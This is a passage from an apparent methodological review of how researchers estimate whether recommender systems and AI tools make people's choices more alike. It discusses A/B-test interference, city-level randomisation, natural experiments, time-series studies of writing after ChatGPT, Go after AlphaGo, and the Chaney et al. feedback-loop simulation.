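Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a travel site recommends one hotel to half its users, who fill it. Control users who would have stayed there have to choose other hotels, so the control group's choices become more varied than they would have been without the recommender. The gap between the groups then overstates how much the recommender has made people's choices alike.

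Shared training data cause a further problem, even if users never influence one another directly. Suppose people without a recommender give 20% of their plays to a hit song. The recommender increases this by 0.6 times the song's share of all plays in its training data, and the service keeps retraining it until the shares settle. If a fraction a of users have the recommender and s is the hit's share of everyone's plays, then

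s = 0.2 + 0.6as, so s = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6a)

| Users with the recommender | Hit's share of their plays | Increase over the 20% without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 13 points |
| 50% | 37% | 17 points |
| 100% | 50% | 30 points |

A randomised test on 10% of users would correctly measure the effect on those users at that time, but a full launch would have more than twice the effect. During the test, the recommender learns mostly from people it has not influenced, which is no longer true once everyone receives its recommendations. The training data was probably diluted in the same way in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, where 77% of users were in the control group. If the retraining used data from the whole site, as the initial training did, most of that data came from people who saw no recommendations.

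Testing more people doesn't solve this, because even a test on millions shows only what happens when part of the audience has the recommender.

A platform can reduce contamination through training data by training a separate copy of the recommender on each group's data. But a copy that learns from a tenth of the users may behave differently from one that learns from all of them. On the German news site, readers with typical tastes clicked more on suggestions based on other people's clicks when more people had visited the day before. Freezing the recommender, as Spotify did, prevents the contamination but also stops the feedback loop, and it can change how well the system works. When a programming error cut the news algorithm off from recent personal data for six days, clicks on its suggestions fell to 11% below clicks on the editor's.

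Interference can even occur within one person's choices. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) randomised films instead of people on the recommendation site MovieLens. For each of more than 1,000 users, they divided the system's 750 highest-ranked films into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group, only asked what the user expected of films from the second, and held back the third. Over six months, users watched about 3.0% of the recommended films, 1.4% of those they were only asked about and 1.2% of those held back.

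This design avoids comparing films that suit the user with films that are merely popular, a comparison that Aridor and colleagues criticise in experiments like Spotify's. But someone with time for one film may watch a recommended one instead of one that the site held back. This raises the percentage of recommended films watched and lowers the percentage of held-back films watched, so the gap overstates how much the recommendation added to her viewing. The design also can't show whether the overall range of films she watches has narrowed, because every user receives recommendations.

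### Randomising whole communities

If people mostly influence others in their own city, a platform can randomise cities instead of individuals. It gives the recommender to everyone in the treated cities and no one in the control cities, and trains each treated city's recommender only on data from that city. This comes much closer to showing what would happen if everyone used the system. Spotify's buckets don't have this advantage because Spotify formed them from scrambled usernames, which scatters friends across both groups.

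Randomising cities requires far more data because people in the same city resemble one another. If each city has m people in the study, assigning cities multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

compared with assigning the same number of individuals. Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all the variation in the outcome that lies between cities. Suppose a million people live in 20 cities of 50,000, and 1% of the variation in their entropy lies between cities. The variance is then about 500 times as large, so the million people provide as much information as about 2,000 individually assigned people.

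The standard deviation of entropy among Spotify's podcast streamers was about 0.48 nats. With that much variation, a study that assigned a million people individually would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.003 nats. A study that assigned the 20 cities would have the same chance only if the difference were about 0.06 nats, nearly as large as the difference on Spotify. Including ten times as many people from each city would barely help, because the differences between cities would remain. Halving the smallest detectable difference would take about 80 cities.

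Measuring every city before the launch can recover much of the lost precision. If cities' average entropy before the launch correlates at 0.9 with their average afterwards, adjusting for the earlier figures removes 81% of the variance, which makes 20 cities about as informative as 100 without the adjustment. A platform could also give the recommender to nobody in some cities, half the users in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing non-users in the half-treated cities with people in untreated cities would show how far the recommender's influence spreads, and the fully treated cities would show whether its effect grows with adoption. But each arm would have fewer cities, so each comparison would be less precise.

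City experiments are less suitable for measuring convergence across a whole country or the world. If each treated city has its own recommender, listeners in Lyon may converge on one set of artists and listeners in Leeds on another. Researchers could instead train one recommender on all the treated cities, which might push all their listeners towards the same artists, but the experiment would then in effect have only one treated group, however many cities it covered.

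## Natural experiments and logged data

Researchers outside a company usually can't randomise who gets its system, so they work from logs (records of what people chose and when) and from events that happened to change the system for some people. Every method for estimating an effect from such data relies on an assumption in place of randomisation.

| Method | What the researcher compares | Assumption |
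|---|---|---|
| Following users over time | The same people when they use the system more and when they use it less | Nothing else that affects variety changes along with their use |
| Matching | Users and non-users who looked alike beforehand | The groups don't differ in any relevant way that the researcher failed to measure |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among users and the change among non-users | Both groups would have changed equally without the system |
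| Interrupted time series | A trend before and after a launch | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at that date |
| Outside shocks | Behaviour with and without an outage, a ban or a burst of demand | The event affects variety only through the system |

### Early evidence from MovieLens and Spotify

Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, used logs from the film site MovieLens to compare users who watched films the site had recommended with users who mostly ignored its recommendations. The films each person watched became more similar to one another over time in both groups, but less so among those who followed the recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* later sought to explain this finding.

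The users sorted themselves into the two groups, and those who are open to unfamiliar films may follow more recommendations, so the comparison does not establish that recommendations slow narrowing. A user also counts as following a recommendation if she would have watched the film anyway. The users who ignored the recommendations still saw them, so neither group shows what people do without a recommender.

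Anderson and colleagues found that the music Spotify users chose themselves was more diverse than the music an algorithm chose for them. This doesn't settle the cause either, because people may use the algorithm for particular purposes. A listener might have Spotify pick piano music every night while she works and choose everything else herself. Her algorithmic listening would be very narrow, but without the algorithm she might have put on a piano album anyway.

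Anderson and colleagues also followed users over time and found that those whose listening became more diverse moved away from algorithmic listening. Fixed differences between people can't explain this finding, but we still can't tell which change caused the other. For example, a listener who becomes curious about Brazilian music may start searching for it, and then use the algorithm less because her taste has broadened.

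Matching would pair each heavy user of the algorithm with a light user of the same age whose earlier listening was similar in amount and entropy. The pairs may still differ in curiosity, which logs don't record. Matching on a noisy measure can also create a false effect. Suppose adopters of a recommender average 2.0 bits of entropy and non-adopters 2.4, and neither group is changing. A researcher matches them on one month's entropy, so the selected non-adopters also average 2.0 that month, some of them because they had an unusually narrow month by chance. If entropy correlates at 0.72 from one month to the next, as GS-scores did on Spotify, the selected non-adopters will average about 2.11 the next month. The adopters will still average 2.0, so the recommender will appear to have narrowed their listening by 0.11 bits. Matching on the average of many months reduces this error.

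### Staggered releases, outages and bans

Companies often release a system in one country before another, so researchers can use difference-in-differences with many groups and release dates. The order of release can bias the comparison, because a company may start with the countries where it expects the system to do best, and behaviour in those countries may already be following a different trend.

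Countries that already have the system also make poor controls. Suppose a recommender lowers entropy by 0.02 bits a month for as long as people use it. Country A gets it in January and country B in July. In the six months after July, entropy falls by 0.12 bits in both, so a researcher who uses A as the control for B will estimate an effect of zero. A researcher who pools all the countries and dates in one regression can make some of these comparisons without noticing. Using only countries that have yet to get the system as controls avoids the problem.

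An outage removes a system from people who did not choose to give it up. But the cause of the outage can also affect what people do. If a recommender fails because a major news event has overloaded the site, people's reading that day would be unusual even if the recommender were working. A short outage leaves people's existing habits in place.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the country's data-protection authority. A researcher could compare how Italian and Spanish students' essays changed over those weeks. Some Italians will have got around the ban, so the difference between the countries understates the effect on those who stopped using the chatbot. If the ban reduced the share of students using it by 30 percentage points and raised the average entropy of their essay topics by 0.03 bits relative to Spain, dividing 0.03 by 0.30 would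 give an increase of 0.1 bits for each student who stopped. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, in which an outside event (the instrument) changes people's use of a system. It is valid only if the ban affected essays solely by reducing chatbot use, and it doesn't apply to students who kept using the chatbot.

### Bursts of demand on Amazon

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses the same kind of division to estimate how many visits to product pages recommendations cause. Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. If she already wanted a hat, she might have searched for one anyway, and the recommendation only saved her a search.

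Their method relies on products that suddenly attract many more visitors while interest in the products recommended beside them stays the same. Suppose the gloves usually get 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on the hat. One day the gloves get 600 visits and the hat gets 27 clicks from their page. Direct visits to the hat, such as those from searches, haven't changed, so the number of people who wanted a hat anyway is presumably the same. The recommendation therefore caused 15 extra clicks from 500 extra visits, a rate of 3%. At that rate, it causes only 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day.

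Sharma and colleagues applied this to nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people and found 4,774 bursts of demand. They discarded bursts in which direct visits to a recommended product also varied too much, as may happen when an author promotes a new book on television and viewers look for the author's older books too. This left about 4,300 bursts. The estimated rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway.

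The estimate assumes that people who arrive in a burst are as willing to follow recommendations as ordinary visitors. Sharma and colleagues found that visitors with a strong interest in the product's category were somewhat overrepresented in bursts. Requiring steady demand also favours recommended products that attract little interest, which lowers the estimate. However, if the 25% applied to all of Amazon's recommendations, they would cause about 8% of product visits. Recommendations had a similar effect in a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where they raised page views by 5–9%.

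The study measured traffic, not variety, but it matters for narrowing because a click that would have happened anyway doesn't change anyone's range. If a similar share of algorithmic listening on Spotify would have happened anyway, the contrast Anderson and colleagues found is mostly between two sets of music people would have played regardless. A shop could extend the method by recording the category of each extra click and checking whether it is new to the shopper.

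### Interrupted time series

When a system reaches everyone at once, no untreated group remains, and the researcher has only a trend with a date in the middle. An interrupted time series fits a line to the period before that date, extends it, and compares what happened with the extension. The usual model is

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + dsₜ

Y is the measure of variety and t is time. Aₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, and sₜ is 0 before the launch and the time since the launch afterwards. The coefficient b is the trend before the launch, c is any sudden jump at the launch, and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

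Suppose average entropy falls by 0.01 bits a month for two years and stands at 2.26 bits when a recommender launches. A year later it is 2.02 bits. That is a fall of 0.24 bits, but the old trend would have brought entropy down to 2.14 anyway, so the recommender's estimated effect is −0.12 bits.

The estimate relies on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without the system, and it also includes the effect of anything else that began around the launch. Adding a comparison series that the system could not have affected helps with both problems. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with false launch dates. If many of these dates produce breaks as large as the one at the real launch, that break is weak evidence of an effect. An unusual month tends to be followed by another, so treating months as independent makes the result look too certain.

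### Writing after ChatGPT

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used this method to study whether people's writing has become more alike. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The project covers more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of them are in the time series, which consist of stories from a Reddit forum, local news articles from Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv. All three series begin in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv series end in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the Patch series ends a year earlier.

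Sourati and colleagues calculated five measures of complexity for each text, including the entropy of its words, the share of its words that are distinct, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of each measure across all the texts from each month and averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means texts have become more alike in complexity, though they could still differ as much as before in subject, opinion or tone.

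The table shows the three coefficients for each source, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant.

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Change in trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008* | −0.04 | −0.0014* |
| Patch articles | +0.0003* | −1.41* | −0.0022* |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 | +0.42 | −0.0021* |

Sourati and colleagues describe a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT was released, followed by a continuing decline as people used AI more. The continuing decline appears in all three sources, but the sharp drop appears only in Patch. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before the release, and did so faster afterwards.

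The size of the decline is hard to tell from the coefficients because the unit of time is unclear. Sourati and colleagues describe time as measured in months, but the trends make more sense as daily changes. Reddit's variance initially rose by 0.42, then fell by 0.0021 per unit of time relative to the old trend. If the unit is a month, the fall would take 198 months to cancel the rise, so variance would still have been above the old trend when the data ended. If the unit is a day, it would take about six and a half months. Assuming daily changes, and variance measured in standard deviations of each series, as in the paper's chart, the extra decline is about 0.5 standard deviations a year for arXiv and 0.8 for the other two series.

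The drop in Patch is suspiciously sudden, because people took up ChatGPT over months and years and any effect should have appeared gradually. A new group of contributors, a new article template or a change in the site's archive could cause an immediate drop.

To link the decline to AI use, Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of AI-written texts each month with Binoculars, a program that flags text that a language model can easily predict. They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether past AI use improves predictions of variance beyond what past variance alone provides. Past AI use improved predictions for arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002) but not for Patch (p = 0.114), the one source with a sharp drop. A Granger test cannot rule out that something else drove both series, and its result does not show whether more AI use predicts less variance or more. The Reddit result is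 also fragile because the test uses 20 months of past values, which means fitting 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

Many other things changed in the same two years. The arXiv abstracts come from computational linguistics and computer vision, and many researchers in those fields turned to studying large language models. In 2023, Reddit began charging for access to its data, and thousands of its forums shut temporarily in protest, which may have changed who posted. A comparison series would help, such as essays that students wrote by hand in supervised exams.

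Variance can also fall because of how the measures work. The share of different words in a text cannot exceed 100%, so if most texts approach that limit, their scores become more alike. Average complexity did rise in these data. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, reports that AI use reduced complexity, which mistakes a fall in variance for a fall in the average. Several of the measures also depend on a text's length, so variance could fall if people began writing texts of more similar length. Repeating the analysis on extracts of equal length would test this.

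Even if AI caused the whole decline, people's own writing may not have changed. Suppose models write a share a of the texts and people write the rest. If the variance is V₁ among people's texts and V₂ among the models' texts, and the two averages differ by D, the variance of all the texts is

(1 − a)V₁ + aV₂ + a(1 − a)D²

With V₁ = 1, V₂ = 0.5 and D = 1, the total variance is 1 when people write all the texts, 1.06 when models write 20% of them, and 0.76 when models write 80%. Human writing is the same in all three cases. The total can rise at first as the models' share grows, because their texts add a second style.

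Many texts are also written partly by a person and partly by a model, and Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has systematically evaluated Binoculars on these. It may miss lightly edited texts, so dropping every text it flags would not leave only human writing. Following authors who posted both before and after the release would at least rule out a change in who was writing. To find out whether their own style had changed, researchers would need samples that the same people wrote without AI.

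In a separate test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variance in complexity fell by a statistically significant 21–50% across datasets and models, a figure that appears in much of the coverage. But in one of the twelve combinations in their main results, it rose by 23%, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of arXiv abstracts.

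This test isolates the model's effect, because the originals and the rewritten versions differ only in what the model did. But the model rewrote every text from a single instruction, with no author to reject its changes, so the result doesn't mean that writing on Reddit or arXiv has become 21–50% less varied. If a model rewrote a fifth of the texts and cut their variance by 30% without changing their average, total variance would fall by only 6%.

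In a further experiment, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer authors' traits, such as age group, personality and political affiliation, from their original texts. The programs' accuracy scores were about 6 points lower on average when a model had rewritten the texts, though still better than chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the programs had not been trained on the rewritten style. Retraining them on rewritten texts would show how much information about the authors the rewriting had removed.

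### Go after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, by contrast, a before-and-after comparison suggests that human play became more novel after superhuman AI appeared. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 other superhuman programs had followed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the record contained. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

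Novelty had declined gradually for decades, as expected when the record of past games keeps growing. After 2016–17 it rose sharply. The analysis controls for fixed differences between players, so the arrival of more inventive players cannot by itself explain the rise. Novelty also rose in games where the novel move differed from the one ranked best by KataGo, a superhuman program, so players were not simply copying the programs' preferred moves.

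Shin and colleagues have no comparison group, but their before-and-after evidence is stronger than the evidence on writing. The quality of players' moves, as measured by KataGo, had improved little for 66 years and then improved abruptly. Few other events in professional Go could explain this change.

However, their novelty measure compares games with earlier games, so measured novelty can increase while players become more alike. Suppose players once used ten standard openings of 12 moves each, so the first novel move was usually the 13th. Then everybody adopts the same new opening of seven moves and improvises from the eighth. The first novel move now comes five moves earlier, even though the number of standard openings has fallen from ten to one. Comparing players' openings with one another within each year would show whether this has happened.

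### AI and the range of topics in science

Research papers are another large public record. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on 41.3 million of them from six natural sciences. A language model classified 310,957, or 0.75%, as using AI. Since the papers date back to 1980, "AI" here includes older machine learning methods as well as chatbots.

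Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a vector and repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't. They measured the range of each sample as the distance from its centre to its most distant paper. The median range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and AI papers had a smaller range in more than 70% of the sub-fields. This measure depends heavily on the most unusual paper in a sample, but AI papers also had lower entropy across topics.

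Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than papers that didn't. They describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the comparison doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The papers that used AI are a small group, and they could be narrow without pushing any topic out of science.

Papers that share a method may also cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers, whatever the method is. Papers that use X-ray crystallography, for instance, are about things that form crystals. AI papers also share terms such as "neural network", which may bring their vectors closer together even when their subjects are far apart. Repeating the measurement for several other methods would show whether AI papers are unusually narrow.

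Self-selection is a further problem, because scientists who already work on topics that suit AI may be more likely to use it. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI with others who had similar early careers, but they matched them on citations and output because they were studying career success. That comparison doesn't show which topics the scientists would have chosen without AI.

They also divided topics into ten tiers by each of several characteristics, such as funding and the availability of data, and AI papers were narrower within every tier. This makes it less likely that those characteristics explain the whole gap. But the tiers control for one characteristic at a time, and topics in the same tier can still differ in how well they suit AI. AI was more common in topics with more data, which suggests that the topic often determines whether scientists use AI. However, Hao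 and colleagues measured available data by how often papers mention words such as "dataset", which AI papers probably use more regardless of how much data the topic has. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI tends to be more novel in the subjects it studies and how it combines existing ideas. The two results are compatible, because many papers can each contain something new while clustering around the same few problems. Neither shows what the same scientists would have studied without AI. A better test would follow scientists for several years before and after they gained access to a tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It would compare the change in their range of topics with the change among scientists in neighbouring fields who had no use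 for the tool.

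## How the algorithmic confounding simulation works and what it found

A study of a live platform can observe each person under only one system at a time. In a simulation, a researcher can run several recommenders on the same users, with the same tastes and catalogue, for as long as necessary, and compare the outcomes. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) emphasises the control this gives. A researcher can make two simulated platforms identical except for the feature under study, whereas real platforms differ in many ways at once. Simulation also avoids testing such questions on real users, which companies may find risky or even unethical, as Chaney (2021) notes in *Recommendation System Simulations*.

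Simulated users do whatever the researcher has programmed them to do, so a simulation can show that a feedback loop can make people more alike under certain assumptions, but not that one has done so on any real platform. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues is worth examining in detail because other researchers have rebuilt it and reused its measure.

### How the simulated users choose

Each simulated user has a taste made up of 20 numbers that add up to 1, and each item has 20 attributes that also add up to 1. An item's utility, meaning how much a user would get out of it, is very close to the total from multiplying each taste number by the matching attribute and adding the results. With two attributes instead of 20, a user whose taste is 0.7 comedy and 0.3 horror would get about 0.62 from a film that is 0.8 comedy and 0.2 horror (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Some tastes are much more common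 than others, but the catalogue covers all the attributes about equally, so everyone can find something they like. Tastes and attributes stay fixed throughout a run.

The utility V of an item has two parts:

V = P + Q

The user knows P before choosing, for example from a trailer or a review, and discovers Q only afterwards. The platform has no data on either part, so it has to estimate users' tastes from their choices.

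At every step, each user chooses exactly one item, and never the same item twice. If an item is in position n on her list, its score is

n^(−0.8) × P

and she takes the item with the highest score. The first factor represents limited attention, and Chaney and colleagues chose it to approximate how clicks fall with position. They report that their results also held with other discounts.

Suppose a user knows that the item in position 10 is worth 0.9 to her and the item in position 1 is worth 0.3. Ten to the power −0.8 is about 0.16, so the better item scores 0.9 × 0.16, or about 0.14, and she chooses the worse one, which scores 0.3. She would choose the better item if it were in position 3, where it would score 0.37, but not in position 4, where it would score just under 0.3. A recommender that ranks a user's favourite item only a few places too low can therefore lead her to choose one worth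 a third as much to her.

### Six recommenders, trained once or at every step

Each simulated world has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Chaney and colleagues ran ten worlds with different random numbers and averaged the results. They compared six recommenders, two of which served as reference points.

| Recommender | How it orders the items |
|---|---|
| Popularity | By how many users have chosen each item |
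| Content filtering | By how well an item's labels match the user's earlier choices |
| Matrix factorisation | By patterns in everyone's earlier choices |
| Social filtering | By what people in the user's social network have chosen |
| Random | In random order |
| Ideal | By how much utility the user would really get |

The recommenders followed two training schedules. In the first, users saw only the newest items, in random order, for 50 steps. The recommenders then trained once on the choices from those steps and ran for another 50. In the second, this start-up period lasted ten steps, and the recommenders retrained at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the choices so far. Only the second schedule contains the full feedback loop, in which a recommender repeatedly learns from choices it has influenced. Under both schedules, the platform mixed new items with the recommended ones to represent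 things people find by other means.

The paper says that each run lasted 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to only 100. At ten new items per step, 100 steps would produce 1,000 items, which may explain the discrepancy. *T-RECS*, which rebuilt the simulation from the published description, used 100 steps.

### Similarity beyond the ideal

Chaney and colleagues measured convergence as the change in the Jaccard index relative to the same users under the ideal recommender. Suppose two users have each chosen ten items. Under matrix factorisation, they share four of the 16 items that either has chosen, so their index is 0.25. Under the ideal recommender, they share two of 18, so their index is 0.11. The change is 0.14. A positive change means the users' choices are more alike than they would be if each received the best possible recommendations.

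Every user chooses one item per step, so histories are equally long under every recommender. Heavier use therefore can't raise the overlap in this simulation, although it can on a real platform.

### More alike with every retraining

After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. It probably faded because the recommenders could suggest only items that existed when they were trained. As users ran out of good older items, they would have turned to the new ones, which the platform mixed in at random.

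When the systems were retrained at every step, all of them except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the difference kept growing. This was true both for users compared with their nearest neighbours and for users paired at random. Among random pairs, popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. Matrix factorisation and social filtering were in between, with similar effects.

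The loop is easiest to follow in the popularity recommender. Suppose six users have chosen item X and five have chosen item Y by the end of the start-up period, so X is first on the list and Y second. A user comparing the two will choose Y only if it is worth at least 1.74 times as much to her as X, so most users who haven't had X yet will choose X. When the recommender retrains, X has a large lead. The original one-user lead may have come from the random order of the start-up lists, but the data now seem to show that people strongly prefer X. Users who have already had X move on to other items near the top, so everyone works through much the same list.

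With repeated training, users of the popularity and matrix factorisation recommenders got less utility than users who saw items in random order, so the extra similarity did not come with better choices. Content filtering and social filtering did better than random order. Chaney and colleagues suggest that this is because item labels and social networks gave these two systems information more stable than past choices. But that information was also accurate, because the simulation derived the labels from the items' true attributes and connected users whose true tastes were similar. The advantage could be smaller for a shop with badly labelled products, or on a social network where people mostly follow their colleagues.

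The users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal recommender had generally also become the most like their nearest neighbour, but this similarity did not necessarily cause the loss. Chaney and colleagues point out that a recommender may represent people with unusual tastes poorly. If its estimate of someone's taste is wrong, it will give her poor suggestions, and they may also be the same ones it gives to people she doesn't resemble.

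The results for random pairs also help explain why the pooled Gini coefficient was higher under matrix factorisation than under content filtering, even though both made nearest neighbours about equally alike. Matrix factorisation made randomly paired users more alike, and when such users' choices overlap more, a few items usually account for a larger share of all choices.

Confounding also distorted the standard way of comparing recommenders, which is to train them on part of a dataset and test how well they predict the rest. Chaney and colleagues simulated two identical communities, one using social filtering and the other matrix factorisation. They trained both recommenders on 80% of each community's choices and tested them on the other 20%. Each recommender did better on data from the community that had used it, although social filtering gave users more utility in both cases. A company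 that tests a replacement on its own logs may therefore keep its current recommender even if the replacement would serve users better.

### How the choice of pairs can reverse the result

*T-RECS* repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison with 400 runs instead of ten and found the same general pattern. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with whoever looked most similar in the recommender's internal representation, but the researchers working on the replication at first paired users by their true tastes. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment* that the two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds. When the researchers paired users by true taste, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

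Winecoff and colleagues consider both ways of pairing users reasonable, but each can bias the result in a different direction, as an example with four users shows. Each user has chosen ten items under each recommender.

| Pairs | Items shared under matrix factorisation | Items shared under the ideal recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 4 | 2 |
| A and C; B and D | 2 | 4 |
| A and D; B and C | 2 | 2 |

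The average similarity over all six pairs is the same under both recommenders. But matrix factorisation learns from people's choices, so it will probably represent A as most similar to B, and C as most similar to D. For those pairs, the change relative to the ideal is +0.14. The ideal recommender gives similar items to people with similar tastes, so pairing users by true taste matches A with C and B with D, and the change is −0.14.

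The first method selects pairs of users whose choices overlap a lot under the recommender, including those that overlap by chance, and the second selects pairs whose choices overlap a lot under ideal recommendations. Pairing users at random avoids both biases, so the results for random pairs are better evidence that retraining made users more alike than they would be under ideal recommendations. The finding about users with low utility relies on nearest neighbours, so the same bias may account for part of it. A user whose taste the recommender has estimated badly will be matched with a neighbour with whom she would share little under ideal recommendations, so her measured change will tend to be large.

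The replication also shows how much can depend on details that a paper leaves out. Winecoff and colleagues needed months of trial and error to reproduce the main findings of this simulation and one other. For example, they couldn't tell from the paper whether a new item stayed on a user's list after the step in which the platform mixed it in. *T-RECS* recommends that future studies publish confidence intervals, because without them it is hard to tell whether two simulations' results differ because of their assumptions or only by chance.

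### What the assumptions leave out

The main baseline is an ideal recommender, so the result means that users became more alike than would have been best for them. It doesn't show that they became more alike than they would have been without a recommender. The random recommender is the simulation's closest case to having none, but its users still choose from a list whose order strongly affects them.

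Chaney later argued that simulations should make realistic comparisons, since no company can deploy an ideal recommender. She also warned that a simulation will overestimate a recommender's effect if users have no other way of finding items. In the original simulation, users' only alternative to the recommended items is the new items mixed into the lists. Chaney and colleagues say that this doesn't affect the comparison between recommenders, because the procedure is the same for all of them. But it probably affects the size of the differences, since a recommender's retraining would have less influence on users if half of what they saw came from elsewhere.

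Users' tastes never change in the simulation. Only their behaviour can narrow, so the simulation can't show whether people come to prefer what a recommender keeps offering them. An item's utility also doesn't depend on what the user has already consumed, so a tenth nearly identical film is worth as much to a user as the first. Chaney and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if users valued variety, but they did not test this.

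The items' attributes are also fixed. On a real platform, two video makers with separate audiences might gradually start making similar videos. *T-RECS* points out that the Jaccard index would not change, because the two audiences would still have no video in common.

In the simulation, users know on average 98% of an item's utility before choosing it. The paper's settings give this share a variance of only 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly every user knows between 97% and 99% of the utility of nearly every item. Because the share is nearly the same for every item, users rank items almost exactly as they would if they knew the full utilities. Dividing utility into known and unknown parts therefore makes almost no difference in these runs.

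As a result, recommendations can influence these users only by moving items up and down the list. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, recommendations also give people information about unfamiliar items, which can lead them to explore, but this simulation leaves out that route to broader behaviour. Chaney and colleagues say that a more realistic model of what users know would probably strengthen their findings or make no difference. It could also weaken them, because users' choices would be more scattered if they often misjudged items and each made different mistakes.

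The simulation uses one choice rule for every user, and other plausible rules give the recommender less influence. Chaney suggests a satisficing rule, in which a user goes down the list and takes the first item that is good enough. In the earlier example, a user who accepts anything worth at least 0.25 would still take the first item, worth 0.3, but a user who insists on at least 0.5 would skip it and could reach the item worth 0.9 in position 10. The recommender would therefore have much less influence on fussy users than on easily satisfied ones.

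Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 choice rules against two years of film ratings from 2,461 MovieLens users. They did not test the exact rule that Chaney and colleagues used, but 11 of the 14, like that one, favoured items higher on the list. For each user, they checked which rule produced the mix of genres closest to the one the user chose. No rule was the best match for more than 26% of users under any recommender they simulated. The rules' average scores were close, so some of this variety may be noise, and MovieLens's own recommendations may have influenced the ratings. Even so, the test gives little support for assuming that everyone follows the same rule.

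The simulation has a hundred users, far fewer than a real platform, and Chaney lists how large a simulation needs to be as an open question. One early choice is 1% of the choices at that step, so accidents like the one that put X ahead of Y are more likely to happen in a small community than among millions of people.

### Weighting and logging

One remedy for confounded data is to give more weight to choices of items that people were unlikely to see. Suppose a platform randomly splits 100 users, showing item A to 80 and item B to the other 20, and half of each group choose the item they see. The log contains 40 choices of A and 10 of B, so a recommender trained on it would treat A as four times as popular. Dividing each count by the probability of seeing the item gives 40 / 0.8 = 50 for A and 10 / 0.2 = 50 for B, which correctly shows that people like them equally.

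In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both increase users' utility and make them less alike. They left a full investigation for later work.

Weighting is harder on a real platform, where a recommender shows horror films to people it predicts will like them. The platform needs to know the probability that each user would see each item. If that probability is 1%, a single choice counts as a hundred, so a few accidental clicks can dominate the results. If it is zero, weighting can't help, because the log contains no data on how such users would respond to the item.

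*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes adjusting for the recommender's own predictions instead. If a recommender predicts the same rating for a film from two groups of users but shows it to only one, the response of that group can be used to estimate how the other would have responded. The two groups should be comparable if the recommender's predictions were the only link between users' tastes and what it showed them. The recommender can then learn how people would respond to a suggestion, rather than from its own earlier decisions about whom to show it to. The method also requires some variation in what people with the same predicted rating are shown.

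Both methods need records that many datasets lack, so Chaney and colleagues ask platforms to log information about the recommender as well as what users do. For a study of narrowing, the most useful log would include the recommender's version, the items it showed each person, their positions, and the predictions or probabilities used to select and place them. With purchase records alone, a researcher can't tell whether someone rejected an item or never saw it.

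## What later simulations found and how to judge a simulation

Unlike the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, several others include runs without a recommender. Their results differ on whether recommendations broaden or narrow what one person chooses, and much of the difference comes from how researchers measured the range of a person's choices and what they compared it with.

### The diversity paradox

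The idea that recommenders broaden each person's choices while concentrating total demand owes much to Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. They begin with a market of two products, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Without a recommender, each customer buys product W with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and a customer accepts the suggestion with probability r. While W is ahead, the next customer buys it with probability

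p(1 − r) + r

and while W is behind, with probability p(1 − r).

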